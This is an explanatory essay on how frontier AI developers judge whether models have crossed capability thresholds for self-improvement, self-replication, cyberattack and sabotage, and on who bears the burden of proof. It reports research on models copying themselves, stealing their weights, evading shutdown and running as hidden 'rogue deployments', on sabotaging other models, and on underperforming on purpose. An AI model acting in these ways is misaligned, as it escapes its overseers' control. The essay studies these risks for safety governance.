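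Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends on how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.8 times. That meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if it has to cause all of it. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the threshold could be met or missed under either reading.

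### Claude's share of the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

The February figure supports the rule-out for Opus 4.6. If Claude led almost none of the work in the month of that model's release, the employees were probably right that it could not replace a researcher. The August figure suggests that their answer would have been a poor guide to the company's research half a year later, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because their forecast covered only three months.

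Claude could lead a quarter of the work without replacing a quarter of the researchers. It may lead the easier projects, and some of them may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people kept doing 100 units of work and Claude added 35 new ones, its share would be 26%, but it would have replaced no one. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models to produce the estimate, so errors in those ratings could affect it.

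The skill Anthropic had described as the weak point in April was also improving. In an internal test, Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This component test measures the skill that the old task suites left out. Such a test could give earlier warning than a survey, which detects a change only after employees notice it.

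### OpenAI's rule-out for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the level of a strong mid-career research engineer, is more demanding than AI R&D-4 was. OpenAI ruled it out for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and it did so with component tests:

- **Monorepo-Bench** gives the model a description of a change that someone once made to OpenAI's code. The model has to make the change itself, and hidden tests check the result.
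- **OpenAI-Proof Q&A** contains 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the time and one attempt to explain the cause.

GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessors on Monorepo-Bench and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on the 20 problems. OpenAI concluded that these results allowed a rule-out but did not say what score would have prevented one.

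The reasoning is sound if any strong engineer would do clearly better on both tests. That is likely for Monorepo-Bench, since engineers make such changes routinely. It is less certain for the other test, because each problem had taken a team more than a day. A good engineer working alone, with one attempt, might fail many of them too. Without a human score, a low result could mean that the model was weak or that the problems were harder than the threshold requires.

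In a more worrying result from the same document, Apollo Research had GPT-5.3-Codex sabotage other models through machine-learning tasks. It scored 0.88 out of 1, counting the best of ten attempts, and beat experienced practitioners. The tasks were short and told the model exactly what to do, so they are weak evidence that it could do an engineer's job, but they show that its failures did not extend to all technical work in AI.

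Within nine months, the conclusion ruling out High capability no longer applied to OpenAI's best model. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the High tier for self-improvement.

### Two answers on self-replication

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and two colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave a scaffold to two open-weight models, neither among the strongest of the time, and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B created a separate, running copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine of ten.

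Four months later, the UK AI Security Institute reached a less alarming conclusion about stronger models. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. It tests these stages with 20 families of tasks.

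Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud servers and steal weights from weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

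This is the clearest published example of the reverse case, in which weaker models complete a whole task while stronger ones fail some of its supposed parts. The Fudan researchers' setup let the models skip the hardest parts. The weights were already on a machine powerful enough to run a second copy, and the trial ended once that copy was running.

The whole task in the Fudan study was therefore roughly the third of four stages in the other study. If a model succeeded at installing a copy 90% of the time but at each of the other three stages only 30% of the time, it would pass the Fudan test in nine trials out of ten and complete all four stages in about 2% of attempts. Both groups could report their results accurately and still disagree about whether the model can replicate.

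RepliBench's scores are also higher than a model's success rate would be if it had to complete the stages in sequence. A 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts can mean a success rate of only 7% per attempt. At that rate, a model would complete all four stages on the first try about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could try each stage ten times without anyone noticing, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

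The Fudan set-up was realistic in one respect, because Llama and Qwen are open-weight models and neither has to steal its own weights. That mostly removes the second stage, so the main obstacles are paying for computers and staying on them. But one more copy of a model that thousands of people already run adds little danger by itself. It matters mainly if nobody can find it and shut it down, which the main Fudan result did not establish.

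### Self-replication after RepliBench

In a 2025 follow-up study, the Fudan team reported self-replication in 11 of 32 AI systems, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. This makes it unlikely that the first result was a quirk of two models, but the test is no closer to the full chain.

Models' scores on the UK institute's tests of the stages have also risen. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says two leading models succeeded on more than 60% of its self-replication tests. The institute still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously.

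For a later assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. The models would not need to leave the company to do this.

An agent working inside an AI company may already have access to powerful computers, so it doesn't have to pay for them or pass an identity check. Some of the help that made the Fudan test look artificial is normal there. A model's failure to obtain computing power therefore doesn't rule out self-replication on the developer's own systems.

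## Why similar gaps led developers to different decisions

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both did well on short cybersecurity challenges, but each failed every simulated attack in a newer set of long challenges. Google placed its model below the critical level, while OpenAI treated its model as High.

Developers can respond differently to similar gaps because they have different evidence, word their thresholds differently, or make different assumptions about the consequences of a mistake. They also assign the burden of proof differently. A developer can wait for proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or add them whenever it cannot show that the model falls below the threshold.

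### What the frameworks require

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | On paper, a finding that the model has crossed the threshold; in practice, failure to exclude it | For weapons, a capability; for sabotage by AI, a plausible risk; no cyber threshold | Reaching the critical level, with a separate label for models that Google can't place below it |
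| Early-warning level | Preset test scores | None at present | Alert threshold |
| Can one failed whole task settle the matter? | Possibly, if OpenAI chose that test in advance | Only while the risk is barely plausible | It was the main evidence on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Example | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards, under an older policy | Placed Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level |

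In its best-known decisions, OpenAI treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that it was, but its 2025 framework doesn't include this rule. Under that framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The company wrote the rule down a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations and cites the rule as an example of a safety margin.

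Anthropic used to set a stricter standard. When it released Claude Opus 4, its policy allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model that was probably just below one would have needed stronger safeguards. The company gave no figure for this distance. An earlier version of the policy had called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but Anthropic dropped the buffer because it could not predict capabilities well enough to apply it.

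Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk, but commits itself only to a separate and less demanding list of plans. The burden of proof varies with the danger:

- **Known biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so it doesn't need a new finding to keep them on.
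- **Sabotage by AI systems.** It is enough that a model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **AI research.** Unless its models could replace all its researchers, Anthropic has to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, but it need only be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

The last of these rules helps with the dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its AI research threshold. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, the condition on causes is met, and the remaining question is whether the pace has doubled. Oddly, under this wording Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up the work while other factors held the overall pace steady. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore get different verdicts because one was short of computing power.

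The frameworks also give different weight to a failed end-to-end test. OpenAI sets passing scores in advance, and a model that misses one may stay below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex's zero on CyScenarioBench did not keep it below the threshold, because that test was not among the three OpenAI had chosen.

For sabotage, Anthropic expects its argument to rely at first on the model's limitations, then on other evidence as the risk gets harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has already shifted toward other evidence. Its argument about misaligned models consists of eight claims. Only the first is about what the models can do, so a failed task supports only a small part of the argument. Most of the others are about how the models behave and whether Anthropic would stop them in time.

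### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

The most visible difference is in cybersecurity. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for it, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for helping people break into computers. The policy was still at version 3.4 when Anthropic updated its page on 2 December 2026.

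Under this policy, a strong or weak cyber result doesn't by itself require Anthropic to act. Anthropic still added cyber safeguards for Opus 4.6 without a threshold, and since version 3.1 of the policy it has stated explicitly that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

Anthropic used this freedom in late November 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the release of its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training rather than release.

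Anthropic's delay had similar effects to OpenAI's pause on some work with Astra in August. But OpenAI had named the threshold it was worried about, so outsiders could ask whether the evidence met the definition. They have no such definition for checking Anthropic's decision, or a future decision not to delay. However, Anthropic could act without first settling whether its model had crossed a threshold.

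### Who makes the decision

Neither company gives an outsider the final word. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members, and OpenAI specifies that those leaders can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and the resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

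Anthropic's arrangement gives the decision-makers a possible reason to prefer finding that a model is below the AI research threshold. If they find that it has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic heavily redacts its public report, the company has to submit the full report to outside reviewers. That requirement doesn't apply to a model found to be below the threshold. The trust can still order a review, which reduces the problem, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on models that the company placed below the threshold.

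### Evidence, wording or cost

Google and OpenAI reached different verdicts partly because they had different evidence. OpenAI had 12 passes out of 15 on its own range, in addition to the zero on the outside test. Google reported no comparable success by Gemini 3 Pro on a whole attack.

The wording of the thresholds doesn't explain why the developers reached different decisions. Google's critical level concerns uplift, so a model's failure to complete whole attacks should have reassured Google less than it would reassure a company worried only about autonomous attacks. In practice, the developers' responses differed less than their verdicts, because Google kept its cybersecurity mitigations on.

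Wording matters more in the case of xAI, which compared Grok 4 with a human professional. A model could be worse than a professional at running an attack alone and still meet OpenAI's definition of High by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. Given the same scores for the same model, xAI could have reported a reassuring result while OpenAI added safeguards.

OpenAI's definition of the High level in cybersecurity is also open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 text, criticises the level as vague and objects that it requires "automating", since models might make human attackers far more effective before they automate anything. That reading may be too strict, because the definition covers removing bottlenecks "including by" automation, which suggests that automation is only an example. OpenAI describes the equivalent level in its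 newer governance document as substantial uplift to small organisations, which makes the broader reading more natural. Under that reading, a model's failure to complete an attack on its own is weaker evidence that it is below High.

Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 show that it matters how burdensome the precautions are. The same rule applied to both models, and in both cases the automated tests could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because of its biology results, but placed Opus 4.6 below the AI research threshold, relying largely on its staff survey. The second decision had low stakes because Anthropic took much the same precautions anyway. When precautions are this easy to take, a developer can take them without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

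### What a 7% probability justifies

In the worked example of a reasonably matched end-to-end test, a model that failed still had a 7% chance of being above the threshold. By the earlier formula, safeguards that cost *C* and would prevent harm *B* are then worth having if

*B* > *C*/0.07 ≈ 14*C*.

For safeguards that cost $500 million, *B* must exceed about $7 billion. Developers who agree on the 7% can still disagree about *B*, because it combines three guesses: how much damage an attack would do, how likely someone would be to carry it out with an unprotected model, and what share of such attacks the safeguards would stop. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

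| Damage from an attack | Chance of an attack without safeguards | Share that safeguards stop | *B* | Safeguards worth having above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 10% | 50% | $10 billion | 5% |
| $200 billion | 10% | 20% | $4 billion | 12.5% |
| $200 billion | 2% | 50% | $2 billion | 25% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 50% | $50 million | Never |

Only the first row justifies safeguards at 7%. A developer with the same test results could reasonably leave safeguards off if it doubts they would work or thinks attackers are rare. The last row understates the value of safeguards if a model would enable many attacks of that size instead of one.

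Other developers' models also affect the calculation. If a rival offers the same capability without protection and half of the attackers would switch to it, *B* in the first row falls by half and the required probability rises to 10%. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response, but only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, announces the change publicly, and keeps its own protection stronger than the rival's.

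Anthropic also considers the harm that pausing could cause elsewhere. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not adequately protect a model. If acting alone adds $300 million of expected harm elsewhere, the required probability in the first row rises from 5% to 8%, and a 7% chance is no longer enough. This argument is much stronger against stopping development than against monitoring users or refusing certain requests, which need not slow a developer's research.

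### The case for each burden of proof

The best reason to make developers show that a model is below the threshold is that they control the evidence, since they choose the tests, the token budget and the release date. If safeguards depended on proof of danger, a developer could avoid them by testing very little. For example, the AI Security Institute's runs of 10 million tokens on The Last Ones never produced a complete attack, though longer runs did. The short runs would favour release under a rule that requires proof of danger, but if the developer had to rule danger out, they would not be enough, and it would have a reason to pay for longer ones.

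The same reasoning applies when a model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's framework then calls for tests that overcome the problem or for a cautiously high estimate of the model's abilities. Such a model's failure on a task provides little reassurance until testers have explained it.

The best reason to require proof of danger is that nobody can rule out every possibility. A better scaffold might always turn a failure into a success, so a developer that adds safeguards whenever it is uncertain may never be able to remove them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism, that OpenAI generally doesn't state how much assurance it needs from its safeguards. Unless a developer states how confident it must be, it can't tell when it has proved either danger or safety.

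Precautions can also hinder legitimate work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop such work, including defensive security and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Long-running agents could also trigger the checks. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Internally, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the stricter environments first, which suggests that the precautions had delayed some of that research.

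Developers may also have time to correct a mistake. The essay on OpenAI's framework argues that people will probably see small-scale misuse before anything larger happens. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could then withdraw it. This is a fair argument for waiting, but it doesn't apply to models that people can download, or to a model that causes harm inside the developer's own systems. It also assumes that the first serious attack would be small enough to serve as a warning.

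The cost of precaution depends largely on how long the uncertainty lasts. Suppose the $500 million is a yearly cost, spread evenly, and experts can determine within 25 days, the time OpenAI took with Astra, whether the model is dangerous. At a 7% probability, the developer would keep the safeguards for the whole year 7% of the time and remove them after 25 days the rest of the time. The expected cost would be about $67 million. With *B* at $10 billion, a probability of only about 0.4% would then justify temporary safeguards, compared with 5% for safeguards that stay on all year regardless of what the experts find.

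Real investigations can give the wrong answer, and developers have to pay much of the cost of safeguards before they can switch them on. Still, the saving is so large that a developer should prefer to require exclusion when it can investigate quickly. A developer with no plan to resolve the doubt has a much better case for requiring stronger evidence before it adds costly restrictions.

### What the law adds

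California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI uses its governance document to meet this requirement. The document also summarises the framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act.

These laws largely leave the thresholds to the developers. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's legal tiers for cybersecurity closely follow its existing High and Critical levels.

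But the legal document covers much less severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that can't complete a catastrophic attack could still pose a risk that OpenAI has to assess.

OpenAI also says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This practice could make a model's failure on an end-to-end test more useful, because a developer relying on that failure could state, for instance, that its conclusion holds only for a certain token budget or until someone builds a better scaffold.

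The document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases. OpenAI restricted Astra in August, before the model's release, under the Preparedness Framework instead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting that framework by 18 August. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

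Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate documents, and its scaling policy does not use the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic may therefore still have a legal process for assessing cyber risk, even though the scaling policy has no cyber threshold.

SB 53 doesn't settle whether a developer must prove that a model is dangerous or rule that out, but it can make the developer's own answer legally binding. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune reported, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by not following its own framework. OpenAI disputed the allegation, basing its defence on the framework's ambiguous wording.
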